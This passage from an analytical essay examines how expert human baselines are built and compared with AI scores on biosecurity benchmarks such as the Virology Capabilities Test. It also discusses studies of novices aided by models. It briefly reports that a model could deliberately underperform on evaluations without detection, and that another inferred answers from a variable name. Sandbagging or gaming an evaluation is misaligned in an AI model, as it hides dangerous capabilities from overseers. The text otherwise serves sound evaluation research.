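| TroubleshootingBench | What went wrong with an unpublished protocol | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra: 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals as correct |
| OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific's questions | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts | 80% (their most common answers) | GPT-6 Astra: 63.3%, or 90% with refusals as correct |
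| WMDP, biology part | Theory relevant to weapons | Experts | 60% (for WMDP, with no separate biology figure) | Grok 4.6: 90% |

The human scores in the table measure different things. An average describes a typical expert, while the 80th percentile describes one of the best in the group. The 80% for the Gryphon questions is the score the experts would have got by voting on each answer, which is usually higher than most of them would score alone.

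SecureBio has since written more tests modeled on the VCT. One covers molecular biology methods needed in any laboratory, and another covers practical work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. A third has 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of people have. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored between 53% and 65% on these three tests. SecureBio reports that the model beat every expert who took them, except one who answered only two questions. The model still got roughly half of the questions on the third test wrong, so it lacked some knowledge that a few experts have.

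In 2025, broader studies by Justen, by Dev and colleagues at RAND, and by the UK AI Security Institute also reported that models outperformed expert baselines on biology tests. Anthropic said that year that its models were beating experts on several benchmarks, especially in molecular biology. These results are useful but not fully independent, because evaluators draw on the same few tests. An error in one answer key, or an unusually weak baseline group, would affect every study that relied on it.

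### When a refusal decides the result

On the Gryphon questions, whether Astra beats the experts depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The experts scored 80%, while Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right. Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or about 86%. This suggests that it can answer such questions as well as the experts, unless it refused the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

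OpenAI treats the higher figure as a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. It also warns that the large jumps in some adjusted scores are mostly due to Astra refusing more often than earlier models did, rather than to new ability.

Leaving out refused questions can also make a score misleading. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's pathogen test when only answered questions counted, but it had refused more than 90% of the test. The few questions it answered may well have been unusual, since a model is more likely to answer questions that look harmless. GPT-5.5 refused almost no questions, so its score is easier to trust.

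### Where experts were still ahead

OpenAI's newest model, Astra, falls short of the expert baseline most clearly on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI made this version by removing the answer options from 108 of the multiple-choice questions. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct, compared with 54% for an expert at the 80th percentile.

Removing the answer options made the questions much harder for everyone. The average expert scored 79% on the multiple-choice version, but one of the best experts in OpenAI's group scored only 54% on the open-ended version. Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and people in a laboratory have no list of answers to choose from. The open-ended version is therefore closer to real work, so the models' weakness on it is more informative than their near-tie with experts on the multiple-choice version.

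There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, OpenAI compares Astra with one of the better experts in a group of 19, and the average expert may have scored no higher than the model. Second, SpaceXAI reports 79.6% for Grok 4.6 and 87% for the older Grok 4.5 on a test with the same name, which it describes as finding the single most important mistake in a protocol. Gaps this large between leading models are more likely to come from differences in the questions or grading than in ability, so SpaceXAI's figures probably cannot be compared with OpenAI's expert baseline.

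Models have also trailed specialists at designing biological sequences, which requires working with data as well as answering questions. Anthropic uses an RNA task that human participants had two to three hours to complete. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of participants at prediction but did not reach the 75th percentile at design. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, did better. One of its eight attempts beat the best human at predicting the properties of the top sequences, but its average was below the best human's score on both of Anthropic's main measures.

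Some weaknesses appear only when an expert talks with a model at length. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, including the one that had outscored every virologist on the VCT. They were impressed by the model's reasoning, and some of the experiments it proposed closely matched an unpublished study. But it misread some publications, making claims they did not support, and it repeated a false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. The VCT could not have revealed this. Writing for SecureBio, Cai (2025) acknowledges in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the test covers only single exchanges, in which the model has no chance to defend a mistake.

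### What a baseline is worth once models have passed it

Cai described many biology tests as nearly saturated by the end of 2025. The biology part of WMDP is an example. OpenAI's o1 had scored about 87% on WMDP by April 2025, and more than a year later Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 90.9% and 90% on the biology questions. At this level, Grok 4.6's slightly lower score is almost no evidence that it knows less biology than Grok 4.5.

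Ho and Berg's doubts about calling the VCT saturated also apply to TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI thinks this test may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, but Astra's unadjusted score is only 48.4%. Unless many of the answer keys are wrong, a better model could still score much higher. The VCT also still separates models, with leading scores ranging from the mid-50s to 67%. However, once a model has outscored every virologist in the baseline, its percentile cannot rise any further, and nobody can say what a score of 67% means in human terms because no human is known to have reached it.

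An old baseline that the largest models passed years ago can still help rule out expert-level knowledge in weaker models, such as one small enough to run on a laptop. It can also show when a level of ability first became available. SecureBio could establish in 2025 that a public model had passed the median virologist in February 2024, so researchers can check how people's use of these systems changed after that date.

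An expert baseline can help reveal problems with an evaluation. If a new model scores below experts on a test that its predecessors passed, it is more likely that the model refused questions, the set-up was faulty, or the model deliberately underperformed than that it lost knowledge. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers set it up to do so.

Relying on experts for the answer key becomes a problem as models improve, because a model gets no credit for being right when the experts are wrong. During its evaluations, SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. Evaluators could reasonably assume that the model was wrong when models were clearly weaker than experts, but that assumption is less safe when the model outscores the people who supply the answers.

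One solution is to take the correct answers from experiments. OpenAI has introduced tests in which a model predicts the results of unpublished laboratory work. The model cannot have read the results, and the correct answers don't depend on expert judgment. In one test, the model is given the effects of about half of a set of small changes to a protein and predicts the effects of the rest. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the 0.60 mark OpenAI set.

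A test built on unpublished data can still be flawed. OpenAI retired an earlier one partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that each problem had exactly one right answer. The new tests also have no human scores for comparison. OpenAI set its thresholds for concern through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the thresholds were difficult to choose. Astra's 0.40 is therefore below the level those experts thought should cause concern, but it could still be higher than any of them would have scored.

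## How does the way an expert score is made change the result?

The virologists' average of 22.1% on the VCT depends partly on whom SecureBio recruited, which questions it gave them, how long they had and how it scored their answers. Some of these choices probably change an expert score by only a few percentage points. The scoring rule and the method of combining the experts' results can each change it by 20 points or more, which is enough to change whether a model beats the experts.

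### Who counts as an expert

A low requirement for counting as an expert tends to lower the human score, which makes it easier for a model to beat. For the VCT project, SecureBio required at least one year of graduate research. OpenAI set a higher minimum for its own tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's experts had a doctorate in a relevant field and at least a year of wet-lab experience. A second-year doctoral student could count as an expert under SecureBio's rule but not under OpenAI's.

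OpenAI's definition of an expert covers more fields than SecureBio's. The 12 people who set the human score on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of unpublished laboratory protocols, had doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, so a protein engineer may have had to work out why a virologist's experiment failed. SecureBio's virologists answered questions only in their own specialties, which should raise the human score.

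The virologists chose their own specialties, and anyone who overestimated their knowledge of a method would have lowered the average. Recruitment could also bias the score, though the direction is harder to predict. People who agree to take a hard test for an AI project may be more junior than the field as a whole, or more confident. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for these evaluations, developers should disclose anything about recruitment that is likely to bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from a single research group, whose members have often learned the same habits and so may miss the same questions.

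### Which questions the experts see

Test designers' reasons for discarding questions affect the human score. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This probably lowered the experts' scores as well as the novices', because it took out some of the easiest questions.

Removing questions on which experts disagree raises expert scores, because the remaining questions have more settled answers, which a new expert is more likely to give. OpenAI applied a similar filter to TroubleshootingBench. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI collected more than 100 protocols, had experts check their quality and kept 52. Biologists would probably have scored lower on the unfiltered set, which would have had more questions with unclear or wrong answers.

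Testing people on hundreds of questions is slow and expensive, so evaluators sometimes give them a shortened test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Wei and colleagues, in their 2025 recommendations on human baselines, warn that this may make the results less comparable with a model's. If the shortened test contains easier questions, the experts will score higher than they would on the full test. OpenAI avoided this problem on TroubleshootingBench by scoring models on the same 52 questions it gave the experts, one for each protocol.

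### Time, tools and effort

The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had up to 90 minutes for each virology question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts would probably have scored higher with 90 minutes, since they would know what to look up and how to judge what they found. The internet-only novices' scores barely changed as they worked, but they lacked the background to use the extra time well.

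The experts also could not consult colleagues, though they normally would in a laboratory. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls that doctoral students with a failed experiment would show pictures of their cells or gels to several colleagues who knew the technique. The virologists therefore probably scored lower on the test than they could have at work. Barring help from colleagues makes more sense for testing whether a model can replace one adviser than for testing whether it can replace a department.

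Rules about internet access matter most for tests like ProtocolQA, because the original protocols are online. Wallace and colleagues blocked models from websites where they could find the answers, but they don't specify in their description of the test what the experts could consult. If the experts could look up the original protocols, they had an advantage over the models when they scored 54% on the open-ended version.

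OpenAI's *deep research system card* gives a sense of how much finding help online can raise a score, though for hacking challenges rather than biology. OpenAI's web-browsing research agent solved about 57% of college-level challenges, but only 39% after OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions online.

Effort is harder to equalise than time. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tests by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with difficult questions. Paying experts for correct answers would presumably raise their scores.

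Models often get much more preparation than the experts they are compared with. Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI planned to release openly, could become if someone trained it for harm. They ran it at its highest reasoning setting and gave it extra training on protocols in which another model had inserted errors, which is close to practising for ProtocolQA. It still scored below the experts' 54%. A low score after that much preparation is better evidence of a real weakness than a low score without it. When a well-prepared model beats the experts, some of its lead may come from the preparation.

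### How exact-match scoring stretches a gap

The VCT's exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so it can turn small differences in accuracy on individual statements into large differences in score. Suppose every question had seven statements, and a person had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. The chance of getting the whole question right would be that chance raised to the seventh power. Someone who judged 80.6% of statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 88.9% correctly would get about 44%.

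These are roughly the scores of the average virologist and o3. A doubled score can therefore reflect a gap of about eight percentage points per statement. The same calculation gives the following figures for other results on the test.

| Who or what took the test | Score on the VCT | Accuracy per statement, if every question had seven independent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% | 65.4% |
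| Expert virologists | 22.1% | 80.6% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 83.2% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 88.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | 94.5% |

The right-hand column is an illustration, because the real judgements are not independent. Someone who misreads an experiment is likely to get several statements about it wrong together. When mistakes cluster, they affect fewer questions, so a person could reach the same score with a lower accuracy per statement. Mistakes may also cluster more for people than for models, or less, so close results could appear in the wrong order in the column.

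The number of statements per question also changes the gap between the experts and the model, even if their accuracies stay the same. At 80.6% accuracy for the experts and 88.9% for the model, a test with four statements per question would produce scores of about 42% and 62%, so the model's score would be about one and a half times the experts'. With ten statements, the scores would be about 12% and 31%, and the model's would be more than two and a half times the experts'.

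In the illustration, the virologist misjudges 19.4% of statements and o3 misjudges 11.1%. That gap of about eight points per statement means the model makes about 43% fewer mistakes. Whether exact-match scoring exaggerates this advantage depends on the work. If one wrong decision ruins an experiment, it is realistic to give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a researcher can notice the mistake and try again, partial credit gives a better picture.

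Zhang and colleagues tried a form of partial credit called edit distance, which counts the selections a person would have to add or remove to correct an answer. In the seven-statement illustration, the virologist would need about 1.4 corrections per question and o3 about 0.8. Novices with models also did better than the internet-only group by this measure on all three of the study's tests in this format, so the scoring rule did not create the difference between the two groups, though it may have enlarged it.

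A developer can also undermine a comparison with experts by testing its model in a different format. OpenAI first tested o3 on an easier version of the VCT in which each question had a single correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on this version. In the experts' format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

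The easier format hid the improvement from o1 to o3. It would also have inflated the lead over the virologists' average from 22 points (at a score of 44%) to 37 points (at 59%). The early version had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for the whole change.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had published without any. They found the model ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on three others. On the virology test, as they acknowledge, the experts' score came from a harder format than the model's, so the comparison favours the model.

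Changing the question format affects people and models differently. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, some test designers have found that questions with several correct options can be harder for models than open-ended ones, where fluent writing can make up for limited knowledge.

### Average, best or combined expert

Evaluators can score the same panel's answers in different ways, and the choice can determine whether a model beats the experts. OpenAI did this when it tested o1 and some of its other models on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge that it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. Every model beat the median expert's score of 57%, but none beat the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

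The two scores are 23 points apart because experts who get a question wrong tend to choose different wrong answers. Suppose ten experts answer a question with four options. Four choose the correct one, and the other six split evenly among the three wrong ones. Only 40% of the experts are right, but the correct answer is still the most common. Voting helps less when many experts share a misconception.

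Pooling answers helps a model less than it helps experts. Wallace and colleagues had multiple copies of gpt-oss answer the same set of questions and took the most popular choice, but this did not improve the score, presumably because the copies made many of the same mistakes. An expert consensus is therefore a demanding baseline, and it represents the advice of a whole panel of cooperative specialists, which few attackers could obtain. A model that beats the median expert but not the consensus offers roughly as much help as one such specialist.

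The expert score of 54% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA is the 80th percentile of experts' scores, so the median is lower. As a rough estimate, if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 12 points, the median would be about 44%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% or 45.4%, depending on how refusals count, which would put it about level with a typical expert.

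For long questions about biological threats, OpenAI compared o1's answers with an expert answer chosen at random from the three that had scored highest. A version of o1 without its safeguards won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution. Top-scoring answers are a harder standard than the average expert's, and if the best answers to different questions came from different people, no single expert on the panel met it. Fluent writing may have helped the model, although OpenAI reformatted the experts' answers to reduce differences in style.

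Unlike people who vote separately, a team can discuss a question, divide the work and defer to whoever has done the procedure before. It could therefore score higher than a vote, or lower if a confident senior member talked everyone into the wrong answer. A claim that a model matches a team of top virologists needs a score from an actual team working under stated rules, since the average of virologists who had to work alone is a poor substitute. The VCT's answer key is the agreed view of a few virologists, so a team of similar people would probably score far above the individual average of 22.1%.

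### How much a small panel can establish

The VCT's human score is the average for 36 virologists, and a different 36 would have produced a somewhat different average. The likely size of this error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. If the standard deviation were 12 points, the likely error would be 12 divided by 6, or 2 points. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about four points either side of the average, from roughly 18% to 26%.

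The 12-point standard deviation is an assumption, but two published figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's estimate of 31% for an 80th-percentile virologist implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if the scores follow a bell curve. SecureBio's percentiles suggest a wider spread of about 17 points, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 33.6% was well above the virologists' average but only at the 75th percentile. A standard deviation of 17 points would make the interval nearly six points either way.

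Today's best models lead by more than 40 points, so neither figure puts their lead in doubt. Smaller leads are less certain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models scored 5.5 points higher than the experts, which is close to the edge of the interval even before allowing for uncertainty in the novices' score.

Uneven selections of questions make the average even less certain, because luck affects scores more on a short test. If a virologist could answer 22% of all the questions in their specialty, their score on a random selection of ten would typically differ from 22% by about 13 points. If virologists' true abilities also had a standard deviation of 12 points, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and the interval for the average would widen from four points either way to about six. Selections can also differ in difficulty, so a specialty with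 unusually hard questions would lower the score of everyone who chose it.

Evaluators also have to decide how much weight each person gets. If one expert gets one of two questions right and another gets eight of 40 right, averaging their scores gives 35%, while pooling their 42 answers gives 21%. Averaging counts the expert who answered two questions as much as the one who answered 40.

High percentiles are less certain than averages. With 12 experts, as on TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two people could change it noticeably. If the standard deviation is again 12 points, the 95% interval is about seven points either way for the average of 12 people and about ten for their 80th percentile. The experts' 80th percentile of 36.4% could then plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 46%. Astra's score of 48.4%, with refusals counted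 as wrong, is just above that range.

The confidence intervals that developers publish for a model's score don't cover uncertainty in the expert score it is compared with, and they can be too narrow even for the model's own score. In its deep research system card, OpenAI warns that its usual method can understate uncertainty on very small tests, because it accounts for variation between a model's attempts at the same question but treats the set of questions as fixed. In an extreme case, a model that always got the same 26 of 52 questions right would have an interval of zero width, even though another 52 questions of the same kind could easily have moved its score by seven points. Giving people and models the same questions removes part of this problem, because a hard set lowers both scores.

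### Baselines from before experts used models

An expert score describes specialists at a particular time. When SecureBio asked some of its participants in 2025 whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no, so banning models from the test matched how these virologists worked. But almost all of them also expected that a model as good as they were at such problems would make them much more productive, so some may well use models now. A baseline recorded without models in 2024 or 2025 shows what trained people could do on their own, not what specialists who now work with models can do.

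Developers keep using old baselines. When OpenAI compared o1 with experts, it reused answers it had collected for its evaluation of GPT-4o. OpenAI was already using the 54% expert baseline on ProtocolQA in 2025, and still uses it as the comparison for Astra.

Reusing an old expert score lets readers compare models released years apart against the same standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that human performance is a more stable reference point than the best recent model. An unaided expert is arguably also the right standard for testing whether a model supplies knowledge that only specialists used to have. But citing the old score to show that models have overtaken today's virologists is misleading, because those virologists can use the same models.

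Repeating a baseline under the original rules is also getting harder. Evaluators would have to keep AI-written summaries out of the experts' web searches. Experts who have come to rely on models might do worse without them than their predecessors did, which could look like a decline in expertise. And if answers to the questions have since appeared online, a new panel with web access would have an easier test than the original panel did.

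Some newer tests avoid the problem by using thresholds that don't come from human scores. OpenAI set a threshold of 50% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its life-science model, on a test of predicting which designed proteins would bind to a target. On a DNA-design test, the model had to beat a freely available program at least 80% of the time to count as having significant ability. These thresholds don't depend on how experts work, although the second could become outdated as the software improves. But they lack the main attraction of an expert baseline, because few readers can tell how 50% on the protein test compares with human performance.

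### What a baseline report should include

The recommendations by Wei and colleagues, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on for its criteria on human baselines, address several of these problems. Wei and colleagues want evaluators to define the level of expertise a baseline represents, guard against biased recruitment, and report uncertainty alongside both human and model scores. Tests written for models may need a more convenient interface for people, since a clumsy one could lower human scores for reasons unrelated to biology.

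Ideally, evaluators would also choose the panel's size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. With a standard deviation of 12 points, narrowing the VCT's interval from ±4 points to ±2 would take about 144 virologists, four times as many as SecureBio had.

STREAM's checklist has three items on human baselines: who the participants were and how the evaluators recruited them, how the participants scored and how their test differed from the model's, and how the evaluators got them to perform. The table applies these items to two biosecurity baselines. The VCT entries come from SecureBio's announcement, with details from Zhang and colleagues and AI Frontiers. The TroubleshootingBench entries come from Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's system card for Astra.

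| What to report | VCT | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 36 | 12 |
| Qualifications | Virologists; the project's minimum was one year of graduate research | Doctorate in one of four fields and at least a year in a wet lab |
| Recruitment | At a conference and by email | Not described |
| Human score | 22.1% (average) | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| Uncertainty in the human score | Not given | Not given |
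| Differences from the model's test | Experts answered selections in their own specialties; SecureBio also compared scores on matched questions | Same 52 questions |
| Time and resources | 15 to 30 minutes a question; no language models or colleagues | Not described |

The VCT baseline is better documented than TroubleshootingBench's, but the details are spread across several documents. Under STREAM, a developer who quotes an expert score should give these details in its own report, even if another organisation tested the experts. TroubleshootingBench has the cleaner comparison because everyone was given the same questions. However, a reader can't tell how long its 12 scientists had for each question or whether they could search the web, and either could have changed the 36.4% baseline considerably.

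Developers' own reports have had similar gaps. Reed and colleagues found that, of three detailed model reports from spring 2025, none gave both human scores for the virology test and labelled confidence intervals for the models' results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's left out the intervals, and Google DeepMind's left out the human scores.

Full reporting also shows how imprecise a baseline can be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example answer in which 15 hypothetical experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 70% would be eight points above their average but still within that interval.

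## Does a novice with a model perform as well as an expert?

A novice with several good models and plenty of time scores about as well on written biology questions as an expert without models. The main evidence is the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study clearly shows that models helped the novices, but its evidence that the novices outperformed the experts is much weaker.

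### Two groups of novices and eight tests

Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran the study with colleagues at Oxford and Berkeley. They recruited 57 people in two cohorts. The ten people in the non-STEM cohort had mostly studied subjects like English, film and psychology, although two had studied computing. Over two months they answered short questions, alternating between tasks with and without models.

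Each of the ten participants worked both with and without a model, so differences in ability between them largely cancel out. But someone could learn biology from a model and use it on a later task without one, which would make the models look less helpful than they were.

The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without models, and most did a single long task. Because this design compares different people, nobody could carry knowledge from one condition to the other, but chance differences in ability affect the results more.

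Participants with models could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, and compare their answers. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources.

| Test | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
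| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours | Non-STEM |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours | Non-STEM |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours | Non-STEM |
| LAB-Bench | Everyday research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours | Non-STEM |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours | Non-STEM |
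| World Class Biology | Research problems in up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours | Non-STEM |
| ABC-Bench | DNA design and laboratory automation on a computer | 3 | 5 hours | STEM |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours | STEM |

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

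Novices with models did better than novices without them on all of the eight tests except Long-Form Virology. The next table gives the main average scores. For standalone models on the VCT, it shows o3's score on the full test, which SecureBio measured separately.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3) |
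| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues found an overall odds ratio of 4.16 for accuracy between novices with models and novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose by a smaller factor, but they describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, makes the same mistake in calling them roughly four times more accurate.

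The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. An odds ratio of 4.16 therefore means that models raised the odds from 0.053 to about 0.219. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a chance, which here is 0.219 divided by 1.219, or about 18%. The study reports accuracies of about 5% and just over 17%, which is consistent with this calculation if the 5% is rounded. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with models.

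The two ratios are almost the same when both groups are nearly always wrong. The study's other results show that the difference between them grows as scores rise.

| Test | Without models | With models | Ratio of accuracies | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, adjusted | About 5% | Just over 17% | About 3.5 | 4.16 |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
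| DNA fragment design (part of ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 |

Reading the last odds ratio as "17.5 times more accurate" would give the novices with models a score of 292%.

The adjusted accuracies also look low beside the scores on individual tests, where novices with models usually got at least a quarter of the marks. This is probably because the adjusted figures are a statistical model's estimates for a typical person on a typical question. On hard tests, such estimates tend to be lower than the plain average, because a few easier questions can raise the average a lot without changing the result on a typical question.

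### Did the novices really beat the experts?

Novices with models scored higher than experts on three tests, including those on virology and human pathogens, but lower on the molecular biology test. Both groups were scored by exact match, but most other conditions differed.

On the virology, human pathogen and molecular biology tests, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time probably mattered on the human pathogen test, where the scores of novices using models rose the longer they worked. The researchers had also collected the novices' answers at 30 minutes, and comparing those with the experts' final answers would have been fairer.

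The groups probably also answered different questions. The novices took 60 of the VCT's 322 questions. The experts' average of 22.2% is almost identical to the 22.1% that SecureBio had published for the whole test, which suggests that the researchers reused the old baseline instead of calculating the experts' score on those 60 questions. If the 60 were slightly easier than the rest, that could account for much of the novices' 5.5-point lead.

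The virologists had the advantage of answering questions in their own specialties, but the novices had weeks of practice with this type of question. Some of the study's participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so the novices were not necessarily new to using AI. They may not all have been beginners in biology either, since one participant mentioned drawing on past wet-lab work.

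Sampling error is a bigger problem for the claim. The appendix lists two participants for each VCT question, so novices with models gave at most about 120 answers. If those answers were independent, a score of 27.7% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 36%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. The same calculation for the human pathogen test, with at most 80 answers, gives about 30% to 52%, which just includes the experts' 31.0%. For molecular biology it gives about 16% to 35%, which includes the experts' 32.5%. The true intervals are probably wider, because ten people gave all the answers and the expert scores are uncertain too.

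None of these three results, including the one in which experts scored higher, shows a clear difference between novices with models and experts. The benefit of having a model is much larger than the uncertainty in these results. On the VCT, the interval for novices without models is about 1% to 9%, well below the interval for novices with them.

*ABC-Bench* also compares novices with experts, but with equal time limits. It recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python, and gave them up to five hours per task without AI. On designing DNA fragments, 12 experts averaged 33%, compared with 77.8% for novices with models. On a harder task, which involved getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use, 13 experts averaged 22%, while novices scored zero with or without models.

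The novice groups were very small. Fifteen novices did each ABC-Bench task, and the fragment design scores are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six without. The two studies may also have graded submissions differently. The pattern is still plausible, because methods for designing fragments are well documented, while the harder task had no published method. A model therefore had less to draw on for the harder task, and the novices lacked the expertise to make up for it.

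A fair test would give novices and experts the same questions, time limit and pay, and have both groups work with and without models. Researchers could then measure the effect of the experts' training separately from the effect of the model. The test would also need many more than ten novices, since extra answers from the same ten people reveal little about how other novices would do.

Giving novices more time than experts can make sense, because an attacker may have weeks to work on a problem. The study's time limits are reasonable for testing whether a patient amateur can reach the answers a specialist would give in half an hour. But results under those limits don't show that the amateur has become as capable as the specialist.

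### Why the models did better alone

On the molecular biology test, standalone models scored 49.2%, well above the experts and nearly twice the score of novices who used models. The novices had access to models that could have outscored the experts, so a lack of knowledge in the models doesn't explain why the novices did worse than the experts.

Refusals don't seem to explain it. Scale Labs' summary of the study describes nearly 90% of participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers" to getting the information, which slightly overstates the data. A language model checked participants' notes for mentions of struggling with safeguards, so people who said nothing counted as having no difficulty. The percentages in this part of the paper also fit a total of 77, more than the study's 57 participants, so the researchers may have counted some people once for each test they took. But if refusals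 had been a constant obstacle, more people would presumably have complained.

A likelier explanation is that the novices couldn't tell which answers to trust. In about half the cases, participants expressed doubt about which model was right. One described Claude and Gemini contradicting each other on a virology question, and had to do outside research to settle it. A virologist might have spotted the error at once, but the novice lacked the training to find the flaws in two fluent explanations.

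Some participants also asked the models for something less useful than an answer to the question. One asked for a procedure and then compared it with the answer options without the model's help, which left the hardest judgements to a novice who was less able to make them than the model. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, although this correlation doesn't prove that deference was the cause.

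Under this scoring rule, users can easily lower a model's score by changing its answers. Any change to a completely right answer makes it wrong, and a random change to an answer with one mistake among seven statements fixes it only one time in seven. Suppose a model got 49.2% of seven-statement questions right, with independent mistakes, and a user changed one random statement in half of its answers. The score would drop to about 27%, close to what the novices got. The novices surely weren't changing answers at random, but the example shows how a modest amount of second-guessing can cancel much of a model's advantage.

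The novices' confidence was a poor guide to when they were right. When they said they were 100% sure, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. Models made the novices more accurate overall and somewhat better at judging their own accuracy.

### Predicting uplift from a standalone score

Novices with models reached about half the models' standalone score in molecular biology and 70% of it on LAB-Bench, and they matched the average model on the human pathogen test. Because this share varied between tests, the results don't give evaluators a fixed ratio for estimating uplift from a benchmark without an expensive human study.

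On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best standalone model. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model may help more on open-ended questions. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The table of participants lists 18 questions with one person each, so 27.8% is five right answers, and the lead over the best model is about one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants found full questions from it online.

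A standalone score is more useful for estimating what a user could achieve by giving the model the whole question and copying its answer. Novices who learn to do this should get closer to the standalone score without learning any biology. The novices tested used models from mid-2025, and SecureBio reports that capabilities have kept rising since, so similar novices could probably do better now. How much better depends on whether they accept the improved answers or keep overruling them.

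Copying works on a benchmark because somebody has already written the question and included the relevant facts. In a real project, the user has to do that. A novice's score on prepared questions, like a standalone score, could therefore overstate how well the novice would do without an expert to set the problem.

### Why the long virology task showed no gain

Scale Labs says the gaps between novices with and without models were largest on longer, more complex tasks. Long-Form Virology, the longest task, was an exception. Novices with models averaged 53.4% on it and those without averaged 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on one of the task's six parts and worse on three.

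The researchers suspect they gave everyone too much help at the start. Participants began with a two-hour learning period and a copy of the published paper behind the task. On most other tests, people without models first had to find a relevant source and work out whether it applied. In this test, they already had the best source, so a model could save them less effort. One participant without a model wrote that the task was more manageable than others because it involved less searching and summarising.

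If this explanation is right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and digesting information, and a model would help a novice less if they already had the right document. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and other explanations fit too. The task required exact details, and one participant with models felt the need to check every number against the original source. With only about 15 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

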